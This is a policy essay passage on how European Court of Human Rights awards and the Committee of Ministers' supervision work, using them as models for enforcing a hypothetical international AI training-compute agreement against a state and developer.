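In its judgments, the Court says little about how it reached an amount, beyond stating that it ruled on an equitable basis. It has internal tables to keep its awards consistent but refuses to publish them. To estimate how much the awards depended on the victim and how much on the state, Fikfak statistically analysed the judgments from 2003 to 2015 in which the Court found a violation of just one of three rights: the right to life, the right to liberty, and freedom from torture and ill-treatment. These judgments covered 1,905 cases and 3,166 victims.

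The victims' age, sex, vulnerability and injuries explained only 0 to 5% of the variation in awards. In one Greek case, 47 prisoners received €10,000 each for poor conditions, though some had spent more than eleven years in the prison and others a few months. The following year, the judges started to distinguish by length of stay in similar cases. Facts about the state explained up to another 15% of the variation. Torture cost a state about €20,000 and inhuman and degrading treatment about €5,600, and richer countries generally paid more for torture.

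A court that wanted to deter violations would charge repeat offenders much more. Fikfak found that each additional ill-treatment case against a state raised the award by only €21 to €27, while each additional case about liberty lowered it by €10 to €15. As Ukraine kept failing to carry out its own courts' judgments, the award fell from €5,000 in 1999 to €1,000 in 2015. Judges told Fikfak in interviews that they sometimes keep awards low so that the state will pay and the victims will get at least something. Their motive is humane, but the worst offenders end up paying less for each violation.

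States that appear often in Strasbourg can predict what their violations will cost. Russia's federal budget included a line for Strasbourg awards, set at 500 million roubles (about $7.6 million) in 2016. Fikfak does not claim that Russia planned its violations, but such a small, predictable cost was unlikely to discourage them.

An earlier article, *Changing State Behaviour* (Fikfak, 2018), concluded that the Court's awards met none of the conditions that economists and behavioural scientists think money must meet to change what a state does. It also questioned how well punitive damages would work in a system where states pay voluntarily. This remains untested because the Court has never openly awarded punitive damages. The evidence shows that the Court's awards are too small to deter states, but it does not show that larger awards would deter them.

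### Who pays, and how promptly

In 2025 the Court awarded €99.6 million against the member states, according to the Council of Europe, or about 15 cents per resident. Romania accounted for €69.1 million, up from €1.4 million the year before. Routine judgments and settlements against Romania fell in number over the same period, so the increase probably came from one or a few very large awards. Awards against all other states combined fell from €42.2 million to €30.5 million.

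The Committee of Ministers registered 599 on-time payments and 232 late ones in 2025, so 72% met the deadline. In another 691 cases, it was still waiting for proof of payment more than six months after the deadline. Some of those applicants may have received their money without the Committee receiving confirmation. Ukraine accounts for 329 of the cases, and the war has made it hard for the government to find the people it owes. Azerbaijan, which has less of an excuse, had 112 such cases and made one payment on time during the whole year.

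A state can pay compensation promptly without fixing the underlying problem. Hungary made 78 of its 82 payments on time in 2025, a better record than Italy's 44 out of 83. But 27 of Hungary's leading cases (those that reveal a new problem, usually in law or practice) had been open for more than five years. Sending €10,000 to a prisoner can be much easier for a government than building another prison. Similarly, State A could pay an AI tribunal's award and keep the model.

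### The Russian debt

Russia refused to pay some awards when the sums were large or the subject was politically sensitive. Vaughan, in *How to ensure the implementation of judgments of the European Court* (2026), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, notes that Russia generally paid ordinary awards while it was a member. It refused to pay in cases about armed conflict and its aftermath, and to pay the shareholders of Yukos.

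Yukos was a Russian oil company that the state broke up over tax debts. The Court found in 2011 that Russia had violated the company's property rights, partly because the authorities had enforced the debts at a disproportionate speed and cost. In 2014 it awarded the shareholders about €1.87 billion, by far the largest sum in its history. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the country did not have to pay. Interest has since raised the amount Russia owes to €2.71 billion.

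Georgia has won three awards in cases between states. The first concerned Russia's arrest and expulsion of Georgian nationals in 2006, the second the 2008 war, and the third the hardening of the boundaries around Abkhazia and South Ossetia after the war. In the first case, the judges awarded €10 million in 2019 for a group of at least 1,500 people and told Georgia to distribute it among them.

| What Russia owes, including interest | Amount |
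|---|---|
| Yukos | €2,712 million |
| All other individual cases | €257 million |
| *Georgia v. Russia (I)* | €14 million |
| *Georgia v. Russia (II)* | €155 million |
| *Georgia v. Russia (IV)* | €256 million |
| Total | €3,393 million |

The total covers more than 1,700 judgments and more than 50,000 individual victims, according to the Russian lawyer Grigory Vaypan's article *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The total includes nothing yet for the war in Ukraine. The Court still has about 5,700 individual applications from the conflicts in Ukraine and Georgia, and has yet to set compensation in the cases Ukraine itself brought. The Assembly thinks those awards could reach hundreds of billions of euros.

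In June 2022, after its expulsion, Russia passed a law refusing to carry out any judgment that became final after 15 March of that year. It would pay older awards only until the end of 2022, in roubles, into Russian bank accounts. The debt has grown since, and the Committee of Ministers has mostly just recorded it in a public register.

### The Assembly's proposals of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from the national parliaments, adopted two proposals for recovering Russia's Strasbourg debt. The debt now equals 1.3% of the roughly €260 billion in Russian central bank assets that Western governments froze after the 2022 invasion. Most of those assets are held in Belgium.

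The Assembly wants a fund under the Council of Europe that would receive Russian state assets and pay people who have won cases. The draft covered only the cases between Ukraine and Russia, but an amendment extended it to every case against Russia. The Assembly would reserve the central bank's money for future awards to Ukraine, so the other applicants would presumably depend on other Russian state property. The Assembly also wants member states to let applicants enforce their awards in national courts. For example, a Russian journalist with a Strasbourg judgment could then ask a French court to seize Russian state property in France.

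The Assembly can only recommend these measures, and governments have several reasons to hesitate. Vaughan considers state immunity the most important obstacle. International law protects a state from being sued in another state's courts, and protects its property even more strongly from seizure. Supporters of the plan reply that Russia waived this protection when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, or that a government can transfer the assets without involving its judges, but neither argument has been settled.

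For Ukraine, supporters rely mainly on countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. A countermeasure must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Spending another state's money seems hard to reverse. Vaughan replies that the fund would credit each payment against what Russia owes, so Russia would lose nothing it did not already have to pay. The Dutch government's advisers on international law thought a court might reject this kind of reasoning. If it did, the government that handed over the assets might have to replace them.

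Another difficulty is that Article 46 of the Convention makes the Committee of Ministers responsible for supervision and does not mention enforcement by other states. Three Russians living in Lithuania asked a court there to enforce their Strasbourg judgments, and in February 2024 a single judge refused, partly for this reason. Vaughan thinks Article 46 leaves room for national enforcement and that the Lithuanian reasoning was too brief to settle the matter.

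Other objections are practical. Countries that hold foreign reserves worry that other depositors will be scared into withdrawing theirs. Many applicants are poor and could not afford a lawsuit abroad. The same assets may be needed for Ukraine's defence or for war reparations, and the Kyiv Independent's *Amid EU push, Council of Europe launches rival bid* reports that the EU has a competing plan for them.

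The drafters of an AI agreement can avoid most of these arguments by settling them before anyone breaks the rules. Each party could place money in a named account when it joins, waive its immunity over that account in writing, and agree on who may order a payment. Europe has Russian reserves to argue over only because Russia happened to keep a large part of them there.

### Who is injured by a training run?

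Since Company B's excess training has injured nobody in particular, a judge who applied Article 41 honestly would award only the inspectorate's legal costs.

Lawyers for the other states might argue that B has exposed everyone to a risk that can be priced. Suppose the model adds one chance in a thousand each year of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. But nobody can say whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million, so the award would vary a thousandfold depending on which expert the judges believed. The other states could prove a narrower loss, such as the cost of extra inspections or of strengthening their power grids against the model.

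Compensation suits a harmful deployment much better. If criminals used B's model to steal an average of $3,000 each from 200,000 people, the victims would have lost $600 million, and most could prove their losses from bank statements. The tribunal could avoid hearing 200,000 cases by following *Georgia v. Russia (I)*, in which the judges awarded one sum for a defined group and left the group's own government to distribute it. The tribunal should insist on a proper list of victims, because the dispute over the Karpas award arose from not having one.

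Causation would be harder to prove. B will say that the criminals could have used a lawful model instead, and sometimes this will be true. The agreement could presume that a forbidden model caused any harm in which it played a substantial part, unless B proves otherwise. B had no right to create the model, so it would have little reason to object to bearing that risk.

### Making a breach unprofitable

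A breach pays when G > p × S, where G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and S is the sanction. Suppose the forbidden model is worth $5 billion to B, and B believes inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting the breach. The sanction would have to exceed $10 billion to deter B. If the tribunal took away only the $5 billion, B would still expect to gain $2.5 billion and might well take the chance.

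The real figure is higher, because B would pay late and might not pay at all. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a sanction paid three years after the run costs about a quarter less than one paid immediately.

| Chance of detection | When B pays | Chance that B pays | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | At once | Certain | $10.0 billion |
| 50% | After three years | Certain | $13.3 billion |
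| 50% | After three years | 80% | $16.6 billion |
| 90% | At once | Certain | $5.6 billion |
| 90% | After three years | 80% | $9.2 billion |

Strasbourg's awards against all its member states in 2025 total a little over 1% of the smallest sanction calculated for a 50% chance of detection. Improving detection does more for deterrence than improving fines. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 90% cuts the immediate sanction required by $4.4 billion, while a hundred inspectors on industry salaries would cost $50 million a year. With high detection, judges also don't have to order a company to pay twice what it gained, which will look unfair to many people even if deterrence requires it.

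Judges would struggle to estimate G in each case, so the agreement could set a tariff instead. At $5 for every 10^18 operations above the cap, B would owe $10 billion for its excess of 2 × 10^27, while a company that overshot by 1% through bad accounting would owe $50 million. Governments would have to revise the tariff as training became more efficient. Some of the economists Fikfak cites think that unpredictable damages deter more than predictable ones, but few governments would sign an agreement with unlimited liability. A reasonable compromise is to make the tariff a minimum that judges can increase if B hid the run.

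The condition has two weaknesses. First, a company cannot pay more than it has, so a $10 billion sanction deters a developer with $4 billion in assets no more than a $4 billion sanction would. Second, State A's gain may not be financial. A government that expects the model to give it a decisive military advantage will probably consider any fine worth paying.

### Penalties on states

Unlike the Strasbourg system, the European Union can fine its member states. Under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission can take a state back to the EU's Court of Justice for not complying with an earlier judgment. The judges can impose a lump sum for the delay so far, a daily penalty until the state complies, or both. They consider how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and what the state can afford.

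In December 2020 the EU court ruled that Hungary was violating EU asylum law, mainly by making it almost impossible to apply for asylum. Hungary did not comply, and on 13 June 2024 the court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day. The Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds, as it had done with Poland's penalty over the Turów mine. A year later Hungary still had not complied, and the penalties had reached about €565 million. Italy likewise let a daily penalty over waste in Campania run for years.

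The EU is therefore good at collecting penalties but less good at securing compliance. An AI agreement would have trouble even collecting them, because it would have no large budget to deduct them from. The size of the penalties would also make collection difficult. Hungary's €1 million a day is roughly 0.18% of its economy each year. The same share of the American economy would be over $50 billion a year, and it is hard to see who would collect that from the United States.

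A daily penalty is still useful against State A, because refusing to seal the model is a continuing breach. If the model's $5 billion value arrived evenly over three years, it would come to about $4.6 million a day, so the penalty should be well above that. It should rise at a fixed rate up to a ceiling. Without a ceiling, it could grow too large for anyone to take seriously, as Russia's penalties against Google did.

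### Fines, deposits and insurance for companies

The EU's AI Act links fines to the size of the company. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can fine companies up to 7% or €35 million for practices the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation. The Commission's power over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began to apply.

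Tying fines to a percentage of turnover stops large companies from treating them as trivial, but it ignores what the breach was worth. If B has a turnover of $50 billion, a fine capped at 3% is at most $1.5 billion. B's turnover would have to exceed $333 billion before the maximum reached $10 billion. An AI agreement that copied the European ceiling would therefore leave B's breach profitable whether the chance of detection was 50% or 90%.

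Deposits deal with companies that can't or won't pay. It would be better to require a deposit on chips than on registered runs, because the worst offenders would hide their runs and pay no deposit on them. At $7,000 a chip, B's 290,000 chips would require about $2 billion, which a neutral bank could hold and return when B sold or scrapped them. If tying up the money costs B 3% a year, that is around $60 million annually, which is noticeable but small beside the roughly $2.1 billion that the forbidden run cost. Chips bought before the agreement would need a deposit too, which is another reason to start the register early.

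Insurance is useful for accidents. The treaties on nuclear power make a plant's operator liable for an accident even if the operator was not careless, and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. Under the main western European treaty, the operator's liability must be at least €700 million. A similar rule for AI would guarantee some money for the victims of a harmful deployment. Insurers would also have a reason to check a developer's safety measures, since they would lose money if those measures failed. But the damage from a single AI disaster could exceed what the whole industry can pay, and governments would have to cover the rest.

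The agreement should forbid companies to insure against the penalty for breaking the cap. Otherwise, B could pay an annual premium instead of risking a $10 billion penalty, much as Russia budgeted for the cost of its violations.

### The bill for the example case

Company B should pay the $10 billion tariff, because it chose to break the cap and received most of the benefit. The tribunal would take the first $2 billion from the deposit within days. Every company in the group that held a licence or a copy of the model would owe the rest, and State A would have to enforce that debt in its own courts.

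State A should pay nothing towards the tariff if it regulated B diligently and sealed the model when the tribunal told it to. If it was careless, it should repay the cost of the investigation and contribute to compensation for anyone the model harms. State A would start paying the daily penalty only if it left the model in use, and the money would come from the account it funded on joining. A state that had ordered the run would owe the tariff jointly with B, because it could otherwise let B go bankrupt and keep the model.

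The money could go into the common fund that compensates companies for mistaken halts, with the victims of harmful deployments paid first. It should not go to the inspectorate, which would then profit from finding breaches. Paying should never entitle B to keep the model, because a company with enough money could then buy the right to exceed the cap.

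## Supervising execution through a committee of ministers

The judges have ruled against State A and set the amount it must pay, but Company B may still have its model, and State A still has the licensing system that let Company B train it. In Strasbourg, the judges would now hand the case to the Committee of Ministers.

### From final judgment to final resolution

When a judgment becomes final, the secretariat advises the Committee on whether the case is leading or repetitive. A repetitive case raises a problem the Committee already knows about. The secretariat groups repetitive cases with their leading case so that one plan for reform covers them all. The European Implementation Network (EIN), which helps campaign groups take part in the process, explains this grouping in *Implementation of Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights* (2018).

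The Committee also decides how closely to supervise the state. Enhanced supervision is for pilot judgments, cases between states, major structural problems, and cases where someone needs urgent help, such as release from prison. The Committee takes up these cases at its meetings. All other cases go under standard supervision, which the secretariat mostly handles. A case can move between the two, and governments usually push for standard supervision. In 2025 the Committee moved six leading cases or groups of cases down to standard supervision and four up to enhanced.

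The state has six months from the date of the final judgment to file an action plan. It then updates the plan and, when it thinks it has finished, files an action report asking the Committee to close the case. If the state misses the six-month deadline, the secretariat sends a reminder. After three more months without a plan or an explanation, the secretariat must propose that the Committee examine the case in detail under enhanced supervision. A government can therefore ignore a judgment for about nine months before its silence has any real consequence. The Council of Europe counted 69 reminders to 26 states in 2025, down from 82 the year before.

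The secretariat's lawyers compare the plan with the judgment and tell the government what is missing. They can also use information that outsiders submit under Rule 9 of the Council of Europe's *Rules of the Committee of Ministers* (2006). The person who won the case can write about the payment and the individual measures, and the Committee must consider the letter. Campaign groups can write about any aspect of the execution, including whether a reform works in practice. So can national human rights institutions, which are public bodies, such as ombudsmen, that monitor rights independently of the government. The Committee may consider submissions from these groups and institutions but does not have to.

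According to the Council of Europe, a January 2017 amendment opened Rule 9 to international organisations and set new deadlines. The secretariat sends a group's submission to the government concerned, which has five working days to reply. If the government replies in time, the Committee receives both documents and they become public together. If it doesn't, the Committee still receives the submission, and the secretariat publishes it ten working days after notifying the government.

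The Committee holds four regular meetings a year, in March, June, September and December, each lasting about three days. The secretariat circulates draft decisions before each meeting. The Committee debates only some of the cases, and it adopts the other drafts without discussion unless a delegation raises a concern. The list for the June 2026 meeting had 65 leading judgments, and outsiders had made 49 submissions on 37 of them, according to EIN's *Overview of Rule 9 Submissions* (2026).

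If progress is slow, the Committee can adopt a public interim resolution to express concern or suggest what the state should do. The Committee continues its supervision until it adopts a final resolution.

### The record for 2025

| Supervision in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| New cases | 921 |
| Cases closed | 949 |
| Cases pending at the end of the year | 3,889 |
| Leading cases pending | 1,162 |
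| Leading cases pending for more than five years | 526 |
| Cases or groups of cases examined at meetings | 151 |
| Of these, examined only once | 140 |
| Action plans and action reports received | 883 |
| Submissions from campaign groups and human rights institutions | 225 |

The first five figures leave out Russia, which had another 3,025 cases pending, and the last four include it.

Only 194 of the 949 cases the Committee closed were leading cases, so it may not be keeping up even though it closed more cases than it received. Suppose 100 prisoners win cases about the same overcrowded prison, and the government pays each of them and moves them to decent cells. The Committee can close 99 of the cases, even if the prison is just as crowded with new prisoners. The leading case stays open until the government deals with the overcrowding.

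The Committee used to keep all 100 open. Stafford, who was EIN's director, explains in *The Urgent Reforms Needed to Improve the Implementation of Judgments* that until 2017 a repetitive case could not close before the government had solved the underlying problem. The new approach let the Committee close at least 3,350 cases between 2017 and 2019, including 1,723 from one Italian group whose leading case stayed open. Stafford argued in 2023 that this made it look as if governments had become better at carrying out judgments when only the administrative process had changed. The change is defensible because those applicants had received what the state owed them personally, but the Council of Europe warns that closing repetitive cases is not a reliable sign of progress.

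The number of cases is misleading even as a count of people helped, because the Court increasingly joins many applications in one judgment when its case law already settles the issue. In 2025 it sent the Committee 463 such judgments covering 4,455 applications, and four judgments against Türkiye covered 2,557 applicants. The Committee can't close such a case until every applicant in it has received redress, so one missing applicant can delay the closure of a case covering hundreds.

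Leading cases are a better guide to reform, and the record on them is mixed. The number pending rose slightly in 2025, from 1,149 to 1,162, and 45% of them had been open for more than five years. At the 2025 rate of closure, the Committee would need six years to clear them even if no new ones arrived. But it closed 20% more leading cases than in 2024, including 85 that were more than five years old, up from 45. The Council of Europe attributes much of the increase to extra staff in the secretariat.

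The Committee has very little time for each case. It made 168 interventions in 2025 over roughly twelve days of meetings, or about 14 a day. Stafford calculated that 91% of pending leading cases were never on the agenda in 2022. For most judgments, then, supervision by the Committee of Ministers in practice consists of correspondence between a government department and the secretariat.

### What the secretariat and outsiders add

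In May 2019 the secretariat had 39 people handling about 6,150 cases, according to *Identifying and assessing the implementation of human rights decisions* in the Journal of Human Rights Practice. That is about 155 cases each, or roughly a day and a half per case per year. This is too little time to investigate a police force or a hospital, so the staff mostly have to rely on what other people send them.

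A case from Georgia shows how a government's own account can mislead. In May 2012 counter-demonstrators attacked about 30 activists who were marking the International Day against Homophobia and Transphobia in Tbilisi. The police did not intervene, and they arrested several of the activists. The Court ruled against Georgia three years later in *Identoba and Others v. Georgia* but did not tell it what to reform. The government later reported that convictions for homophobic and transphobic crimes had doubled in a year. Campaign groups pointed out that they had risen from four to eight, out of 49 cases the authorities had examined. The government also reported that it had trained 2,300 prosecutors in 2017. The groups welcomed this, but some had helped with the training and seen discriminatory attitudes among the police trainees. The groups also told the Committee about a much larger attack in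 2013, which the government had left out of its reports.

In September 2019 Georgia asked the Committee to close the case. The Committee refused, and for the first time encouraged Georgia to create a specialised police unit for hate crimes, as campaigners had urged. Without the Rule 9 submissions, the Committee would have seen encouraging figures and had no obvious reason to doubt them.

The Committee closed a Czech case, *Bureš*, in 2018 without that kind of help. The case was about strapping down patients in sobering-up centres, and the government had changed the law and issued new instructions. A Czech group had found that staff were increasingly sedating patients instead, which could violate their rights in a different way, but the group apparently never told the Committee. Campaign groups were making submissions in only about 5% of leading cases at the time.

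The secretariat's lawyers can still do a lot with limited information. They know what other governments have tried, and they can tell a willing government what would be enough to comply. They held more than 280 meetings and other events in 2025, including 30 visits to member states. In the case of Osman Kavala, the businessman imprisoned in Türkiye, they held technical talks in Ankara in October 2024 and visited him in prison. According to the Council of Europe, they then identified three main ways Türkiye could realistically comply. Kavala was still in prison at the end of 2025, so their expertise evidently helps little when a government doesn't want to comply.

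### Governments judging governments

The obvious objection to the Committee is that its members have a reason to be lenient, because they face cases of their own. The rules offer little protection against this. A state that holds the chair must give it up while its own case is discussed, but it keeps its seat and the rules do not take away its vote.

Koch and Çalı (2014), in *Foxes guarding the foxes?*, argue that the Committee is more reliable than this suggests. They found that formal and informal constraints, above all a strong secretariat, limit the diplomats' tendency to bargain with one another. Circulating draft decisions probably helps, because an ambassador who wants to do a colleague a favour has to object to a text that independent lawyers wrote and explain the objection to 45 other delegations. Koch and Çalı also suggest that combining politicians, judges and technical experts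 may produce more compliance than court orders or expert recommendations alone.

Koch and Çalı's argument is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy the system. They reject the idea that peer review works in Europe only because European governments have come to share a respect for human rights law. If its success depends mostly on the institutions, a different group of governments could build similar ones. But no one or two members dominate the committee they studied, and few of its cases affect the balance of power between members.

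Critics say the committee bargains and delays, and the delay, at least, is easy to document. Stafford reports that at the start of 2022, governments had not fully carried out 47% of the leading judgments of the previous ten years, and that pending leading judgments had been waiting an average of six years and two months. The Court first ruled against Georgia in 2011 for failing to investigate ill-treatment by the police, and by 2023 it had given another 30 judgments on the same issue.

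Slow execution isn't good evidence of bargaining, though. Stafford blames most of it on weak national administration, where a small team in one ministry has to persuade other ministries to act but has no power over them. Slovenia set up a working group across its ministries in 2015 and a co-ordination unit the next year, and its pending cases fell from 309 to four within six years. Other states had the same Committee, so the improvement must have come mostly from within Slovenia. The system could be slow even if the diplomats are as honest as Koch and Çalı suggest.

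Outsiders can't easily settle the question of bargaining because the meetings are closed. The decisions are public, but campaigners can't hear which delegation asked for softer wording. Stafford wants the Committee to admit campaign groups to most discussions and to meet eight times a year instead of four.

Another option would be to leave supervision to the judges. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights supervises its own judgments and holds hearings on whether states have complied. *Oversight Hearings, Stakeholder Engagement, and Compliance*, a statistical study of that court, found that the hearings have a modest effect on compliance in absolute terms but a strong one in relative terms. This shows that judges can supervise compliance with some success, but not that they do it better than diplomats, since the Inter-American and Strasbourg courts deal with different countries and order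 different remedies.

For AI, a mixed system seems better than relying on judges or diplomats alone. Engineers should decide whether State A has sealed the model, because that is a matter of fact. Changing State A's licensing law is more political, and other governments are better placed to press for it.

### Who sits and who votes

Bargaining would be a bigger danger in an AI committee than in Strasbourg. Portugal gains nothing if Hungary's prisons stay overcrowded, so at worst it will be indifferent. In an AI committee, State A's allies might share the benefits of the forbidden model and would want to protect it. State A's rivals would want to keep its data centres closed for as long as possible, even after it had complied. The committee could therefore be too lenient or too harsh, depending on whether State A had more allies or rivals among the members.

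Every party to the agreement should have a seat, because even a country with no AI industry is exposed to the risk. The state under examination should be able to speak but not vote. If there are 30 parties, 29 can vote on State A's case, and a two-thirds majority requires 20 votes. State A can then block any decision by persuading ten parties not to support it, which a country that supplies half the world with AI services could probably do.

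Weighting votes by computing power would make this worse. Suppose State A and State C own most of the world's AI chips. Each could block any decision on which it was allowed to vote, and the obvious deal would be for each to overlook the other's training run. Giving every party one vote would avoid that, but countries with almost no chips could then impose decisions on the two that matter most, and those two could leave.

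A better solution is to reverse the default. The secretariat's draft decision would take effect after seven days unless 20 of the 29 voting members rejected it, so State A would need 20 supporters to block it instead of ten. The World Trade Organization has a stricter version of this rule, under which a panel's ruling on a trade dispute stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Closing a case should be harder, requiring both a certificate from the secretariat that the technical measures are complete and a majority vote of the committee, so that neither State A's supporters nor the engineers could close it alone.

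The large powers will object that this gives too much authority to international civil servants, and they may refuse to sign. As a concession, the agreement could let a simple majority extend the deadlines for passing laws or hiring staff, but not for sealing the model. This would give governments influence over the deadlines where delay does the least harm.

This kind of supervision wouldn't work if the United States and China were the only parties, because the accused state would have a veto if it could vote, and its rival would decide alone if it couldn't. To be more than a negotiation between the two governments, the committee would need some neutral members, perhaps three experts whom both had accepted in advance.

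### How often the committee meets

The Strasbourg timetable is far too slow for AI. Nine months of silence is about 274 days, in which B's 290,000 chips could perform 6.9 × 10^27 operations, enough for two more models like the forbidden one. Quarterly meetings are also too slow, because if B began a new run just after one meeting, the run would have passed twice the cap by the next.

The committee should meet within three days of a judgment, and then weekly until inspectors have sealed the model. Delegates based in one city could do this without much trouble. The ambassadors in Strasbourg already discuss the Kavala case at their ordinary meetings as well as the quarterly ones. Once the model is sealed, monthly meetings would be enough, because parliaments and ministries don't act much faster. There will probably be few cases, so members should have several hours for each. Every AI case should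 get the equivalent of enhanced supervision, at least until the committee has closed a few and knows which ones are routine.

### What can be public

In Strasbourg, action plans and submissions are normally public, while the diplomats' discussions are confidential. A government can ask the Committee to keep a document secret if it gives reasons. An AI committee could follow the same approach, but much more of the evidence would be secret, because evidence such as a list of State A's data centres would be useful to spies and saboteurs.

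The committee should publish each measure State A has promised, its deadline, and whether inspectors have confirmed it. None of this helps anyone copy a model or attack a building. Committee members would also see totals, such as the number of chips that inspectors checked and the share of the chips' time that B accounted for. Only the technical staff would see addresses, logs and training code, and the model file would never leave the room where the inspectors sealed it. If the staff's confidential findings contradicted the published status, the staff should have to correct that status within a week. Otherwise, governments would be strongly tempted to use security as an excuse to hide bad news.

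Outsiders would matter as much as they did in the Georgian case, but here the useful submissions might come from B's engineers, electricity companies, chip dealers, outside evaluators, or researchers who notice that one of B's supposedly new products behaves like the forbidden model. Rule 9 would put some of them at risk, because the secretariat sends each submission to the government concerned. State A might be able to work out which of B's engineers had written even an unsigned technical complaint. The AI secretariat should therefore pass on only the substance, in its own words, and nothing at all if that would identify the source. In return, a tip that State A has not been able to answer should be enough to send inspectors, but keeping a case open should require evidence that the inspectors find themselves.

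### The technical staff

A secretariat made up mostly of lawyers could not do this work. The staff would have to include people who can read training logs, people who know how data centres use power, and security specialists who can trace copies of a file, as well as a few lawyers to draft decisions and check State A's legislation. If ten cases were open at once, a staff of 25 would allow two or three people for each. Twenty engineers paid $500,000 a year, the low end of industry pay, would cost $10 million a year in salaries.

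These people should use the measurements of the inspectorate that brought the case but work separately from it. An office that has spent a year accusing State A may find it hard to accept that State A has complied. They also need to be permanent employees. The Strasbourg secretariat relies partly on officials lent by member states, which is fairly harmless when the subject is prison conditions. But an engineer on loan from one of B's competitors would learn a lot about B, and one on loan from State A would have to seek work there afterwards.

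The larger difficulty is that the committee has to understand what its staff tell it. A diplomat can read a few pages and judge whether a prison is overcrowded, but if the staff say there is a 10% chance that B kept a copy of the model, most diplomats will have no way to check. Each delegation should therefore have its own technical adviser, and the secretariat should pay for advisers from countries that can't afford them. Otherwise, only delegations from countries with large AI industries could question the staff.

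### State A's action plan

State A should have 14 days to file its action plan and should have to start on the urgent measures before then. Its first draft would probably contain some padding. It might report that B has withdrawn the model from sale, that the regulator has trained 200 officials, and that parliament will consider changes to the law. The secretariat would send the draft back because withdrawing the model from sale leaves B free to use it internally. Training 200 officials, like Georgia's training of 2,300 prosecutors, doesn't show that they do anything differently, and the promise about parliament has no date.

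An acceptable plan might look like this, counting from the day the judgment becomes final.

| Measure | Deadline | Evidence needed for closure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all use of the model, including inside B | Day 1 | Access logs, and power readings consistent with the work B declares |
| List every copy and everyone who could have made one | Day 7 | Storage and transfer records, checked in interviews with B's engineers |
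| Seal one copy and delete the others | Day 14 | Inspectors watch each deletion and match each file to the list |
| Identify and suspend any model that B built from the forbidden one or trained on its answers | Day 30 | Training records, and a sample of the training that inspectors repeat |
| Collect weekly chip accounts from every developer with more than 10,000 advanced chips | Day 30 | Twelve months of accounts that agree with inspectors' own samples |
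| Make B pay the rest of the $10 billion tariff | Day 90 | Confirmation from the bank |
| Bring a law into force that requires a licence before any large run | Day 180 | The text of the law, the regulator's budget and staff list, and its first decisions |
| Test the power to stop a run | Day 210 | An unannounced drill in which the regulator halts a large cluster within 24 hours |

The whole case can close on day 395 at the earliest, when the regulator will have collected twelve months of accounts. That is slow by the AI industry's standards, but the dangerous part should be over in two weeks, and most of the time is a waiting period to see whether the new system works.

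The first four rows correspond to individual measures in Strasbourg, but deal with a model instead of a person. Inspectors keep one sealed copy because victims might later need it to prove what the model did, and because experts can compare it with B's newer models. Inspectors match the files by calculating a fingerprint for each one, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.

The plan is weakest in the third row. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an engineer could carry out on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can confirm that B deleted every copy on the list, but they can't prove that the list is complete. If the committee insisted on proof, it could never close the case, and State A would have little reason to co-operate. The committee should instead accept complete records, consistent interviews and a year with no sign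 that anyone is running the model. B's managers should also be personally liable for any copy they hid. A final resolution should let the committee reopen the case if a copy turns up, without waiting for a new judgment.

The general measures are in the fifth row and the last two, and they need evidence that the regulator does its job. The drill matters most, because many governments could pass a good licensing law in six months, but a regulator that has never switched off a data centre may find when it has to that it lacks the phone number, the legal papers or the nerve. A developer would lose a few hours of computing time in the drill, and the common fund for mistaken halts could compensate it.

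The committee could close the measures on the model before the measures on the law, because once the files are deleted, waiting for parliament to act adds nothing. But it should publish the two results separately. By day 90 State A could truthfully say that it had completed five of the eight measures, started on a sixth and met every deadline, while still having no law to prevent the next run. Judging State A by that record would repeat the mistake of judging Strasbourg by the 949 cases it closed.

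State A might also miss a deadline for honest reasons, for example because its parliament votes down the licensing law on day 150. The engineers in the secretariat can only record that State A has not completed the measure. The diplomats can find out why the vote failed, suggest a version that has passed elsewhere, and agree to a 90-day extension in return for an emergency decree that gives the regulator the same powers in the meantime. The diplomats are also the most likely to know if State A's government hasn't tried very hard to win the vote.

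## Responding when a state refuses to comply or withdraws

Most governments that fail to carry out a judgment are slow or disorganised, and diplomats can help them. A few, however, have decided not to comply. Short of expelling these states, the Strasbourg system can do little more than repeat its demand more formally each time. State A's government will know this when it decides whether to seal Company B's model.

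### The ladder of pressure

The mildest step is to put the case back on the agenda, as the Committee of Ministers has done for years with Osman Kavala's. Early in 2026 the Council of Europe recorded the outcome of one such discussion as "No decision".

The next step is an interim resolution, which the Committee uses sparingly. In March 2026 it adopted 42 decisions and only two interim resolutions, both on cases that go back to Türkiye's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Implementing ECHR judgments* (2026). Nothing happens automatically if the state ignores one. In September 2023 the Committee adopted one about Myra Xenides-Arestis, a Greek Cypriot who could not reach her home in northern Cyprus. In June 2026 it expressed deep regret that Türkiye had not responded, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe renews call for release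 of Demirtaş, Yüksekdağ and Kavala*.

Infringement proceedings have been available since June 2010. Under the Council of Europe's *Procedure for the implementation of Article 46, paragraph 4* (2021), the Committee votes first on whether to give the state formal notice, and then on whether to refer the case to the Court. Each vote needs two thirds of all the representatives entitled to sit, which is 31 out of 46, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Sixteen governments can therefore block either step by abstaining, without having to defend the state.

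The Grand Chamber then decides whether the state has failed to carry out the original judgment. It does not reconsider whether the state violated the Convention. If it finds a failure, it sends the case back to the Committee to consider what measures to take. The Convention does not list any, and the judges cannot add a fine. The governments that designed the procedure thought the political pressure of a second judgment should be enough.

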